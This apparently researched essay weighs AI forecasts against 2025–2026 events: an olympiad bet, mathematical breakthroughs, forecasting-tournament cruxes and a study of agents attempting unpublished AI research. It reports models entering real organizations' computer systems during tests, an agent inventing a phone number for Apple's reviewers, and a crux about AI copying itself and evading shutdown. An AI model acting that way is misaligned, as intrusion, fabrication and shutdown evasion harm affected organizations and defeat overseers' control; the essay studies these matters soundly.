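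They staked no money. Christiano proposed that if Yudkowsky won, he should get "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning a factor of two. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a factor of 1.1.

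Christiano would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky made the bolder claim, and they looked for an event Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. The best candidate was that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended, which Christiano expected and Yudkowsky didn't. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end was already close, and the winnings would then be of little use to him.

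In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether the results met the terms. A prediction market on the question then resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

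Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought that gold would probably not come by 2025. People much closer to the work had thought the same. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that a colleague asked him during his first week at OpenAI when a model would get gold, and that he thought 2025 was really unlikely.

Luck may have played a part too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, since an AI with four attempts would probably get one easy set of problems. Neither model solved the hardest problem, so that part of his forecast held up in 2025, but it would not have in 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*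 (July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies' systems had perfect scores on that year's problems.

Christiano wrote down in advance how the result might change his views, which makes its bearing on the larger dispute easier to judge. He said that gold might move his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expects, from 30% to 50%. Each change multiplies the odds by a little over two at most. That is a real concession on the main question, but the same multiplication would take someone who started at 5% only to about 11%.

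He also said that few companies had invested in AI that proves theorems, so a jump there would be little evidence about his actual claim, that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He said he had no past trend to extrapolate from, and described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. One commenter thought that even a factor of two was far too large for a bet on which neither man had spent much effort, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. After the result came in, another reader wrote that he had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

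### What both camps expected for 2029

In the joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025, six writers expected that in early 2029 AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". Within about a year, AI had solved several famous open problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". In December Anthropic posted a paper in which one of its models settled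 the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

For mathematics, the forecast has failed more than two years early, though it may still hold for fields in which discovery requires laboratory work. One possible defense of the forecast is that mathematics isn't science, because mathematicians don't need to run experiments. Another is that these systems did not work independently, because people chose the problems. But graduate students also work on problems that other people chose, and they still get credit for their discoveries. The Navier–Stokes case involves a further dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies this.

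Both sides also agreed that AI would be normal before strong AGI, in that it would mostly be a tool and couldn't operate autonomously for long periods. Later events cast doubt on this claim. A run of 88 hours is long by most standards, and the agents in a 2026 experiment described below worked for six days.

Their forecast that AI would soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks has been more accurate so far. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues wrote that AI had started to reach the top of most major benchmarks, and that some of the benchmarks meant to replace them were nearly exhausted too. They also gave evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what such scores prove. Many of the AI-written programs that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, would not satisfy the people who maintain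 the software.

The forecast about everyday tasks doesn't come due until the end of 2029. It reflected a worry that an AI might do well on average but still sometimes fail in ways no travel agent would, such as failing to book a flight and then lying about it. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it forgot where it had stored the right login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. They also report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. These results fit the worry behind the forecast, though engineers could make a lot of progress on the problem in three years.

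The failed forecast weakens the case for treating agreement between opponents as a sign of truth. If each camp were wrong about a fifth of its short-term forecasts and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same forecast only 4% of the time, and their agreement would be useful evidence. But both camps based their forecasts on the AI systems of 2025, which could not do such mathematics. Because their evidence had the same gaps, the two camps may be wrong together nearly as often as either one is wrong.

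According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants in the 2022 tournament had also agreed much more about AI in the near future than about its dangers. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four results in the table above. Yudkowsky and Christiano made the same mistake when they bet against olympiad gold, at different odds. These errors are mostly about mathematics and test scores, where a computer or an answer key can check the work, so they don't show that people will be equally wrong about how fast AI changes hospitals or factories.

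### The cruxes of 2023

The adversarial collaboration of 2023 produced a list of events that would change participants' minds, most with a deadline in 2030. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. As Rosenberg and colleagues define it, the models must plan their own copying without direct human help and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". The evaluator must show this in real conditions or a close simulation. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

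In 2026 several AI companies confirmed that their models had entered real organizations' computer systems during tests. These incidents are alarming, but they do not meet the wording, since a model can get into a system without being able to copy itself or survive an attempt to shut it down. METR is also unlikely to have found all three abilities. In its October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

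METR added that it was not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. This exposes a weakness in the crux, which depends on what evaluators conclude and only indirectly on what models can do. If 2030 ends without such a finding, the concerned participants are supposed to become less worried, even though the evaluators may have missed something.

A less prominent question on the list is closer to the events of 2026. The two groups estimated the probability that developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", a category that includes autonomous hacking. The concerned median was 30% and the skeptic median was 5%. The incidents may meet the behavior requirement, but the developers must also have tried to shut the system down permanently, and fixing a faulty test setup would not count.

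Another question looks settled in substance. Participants predicted whether by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. A solution counts if a panel agrees that people found its key pieces by using an AI. The Navier–Stokes problem is on the Millennium list, and the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026, is on both.

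The skeptics forecast this better, with a median of 20% against the concerned group's 10%. By Christiano's scoring, they earn one bit, as much as Yudkowsky earned from the olympiad. Each participant spent at most ten minutes on the question, so the result is weak evidence, but it does count against the idea that only concerned people foresee AI's progress.

The study's forecasts also implied that the result would change almost nobody's mind about the risk. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The medians for the concerned group were 20% and about 24%, so if anything they expected to be slightly reassured. By the study's own measure, the result is nearly useless for settling the dispute about risk. Yet Scott Alexander used the Navier–Stokes proof against Pinker within a month. It could be a crux in that exchange because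 Pinker, unlike most of the skeptics of 2023, had doubted what AI could do.

The evaluator question is still worth watching, partly because the two groups expect such different things from it. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the skeptics expected to learn from each, and this one came eighth. It came second when they used the concerned group's probabilities for the events instead. In effect, the concerned group expects the skeptics to be more surprised than the skeptics themselves do, and the two groups could bet on that difference.

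### AI agents on unpublished research

The CRUX project, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, has taken up the search for ways to measure which future is arriving. It is not a joint project of the teams behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology". Its core group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, but none of the *AI 2027* authors is among the 17 people who introduced it. Those 17 still have a range of expectations about AI. They include Helen Toner, whose center at Georgetown held the July 2025 workshop, and Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which runs The Curve.

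CRUX's members think benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Developers can train for any task precise enough to grade automatically, which may inflate scores. An agent may also fail a benchmark because of an incidental obstacle on a website. CRUX therefore runs a few long, realistic tasks and closely studies what the agent does.

In the summer of 2026 the project tested whether AI can do AI research, the question at the center of the dispute. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Kirgis and colleagues gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude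 Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The agent couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it. The human authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The human experts rejected both papers, scoring one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' starting ideas. But they tested each idea on small or artificial data, dropped it when the test failed, and settled for something less interesting. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6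 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, though it spent its whole budget in about two days.

The engineering went much better. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The team had to step in only for a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Twelve of the project's collaborators had made predictions before the runs. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Seven of eleven expected them to cherry-pick results, but the team found no significant cheating of that sort. The median collaborator gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

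Defenders of *AI as Normal Technology* can take this as confirmation. AI has automated one part of research, and judgment about what to test has become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Supporters of *AI 2027* can point out that the engineering was also supposed to be an obstacle, and that the collaborators were too pessimistic about it. They can also use one of the paper's observations to argue that if AI reviewers can reliably recognize bad research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do better. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

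The AI companies' own figures are also consistent with either reading. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The companies' figures and CRUX's rejections can both be accurate, because OpenAI's tasks were short and the human authors in the CRUX study had worked on their questions for months. The *AI 2027* side will focus on how quickly the percentages are rising, and the other side on how short the tasks are.

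Even the mathematical results of autumn 2026 do not show which of them is right. An agent can try thousands of approaches to a proof because a computer can check whether one has worked, but no such check exists for whether a research question is worth asking. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard but below main conference standard, and rated their novelty low. Those ratings may be generous. In the CRUX study, the most lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, but human experts rejected the finished papers outright.

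The CRUX team reports several limits to its result. The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted that model's ability to do advanced AI research. Several core team members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that AI might greatly speed up AI research without ever mastering open-ended questions like these.

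They plan more runs with newer models and argue that such tests persuade best when people with different views conduct them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen could therefore say before the next run what grade they expect and how many more rejections would make them doubt a fast takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan could say what grade would make them take a fast takeoff seriously. The original authors would still do the grading, and these advance statements would keep either camp from reinterpreting the grade afterwards.
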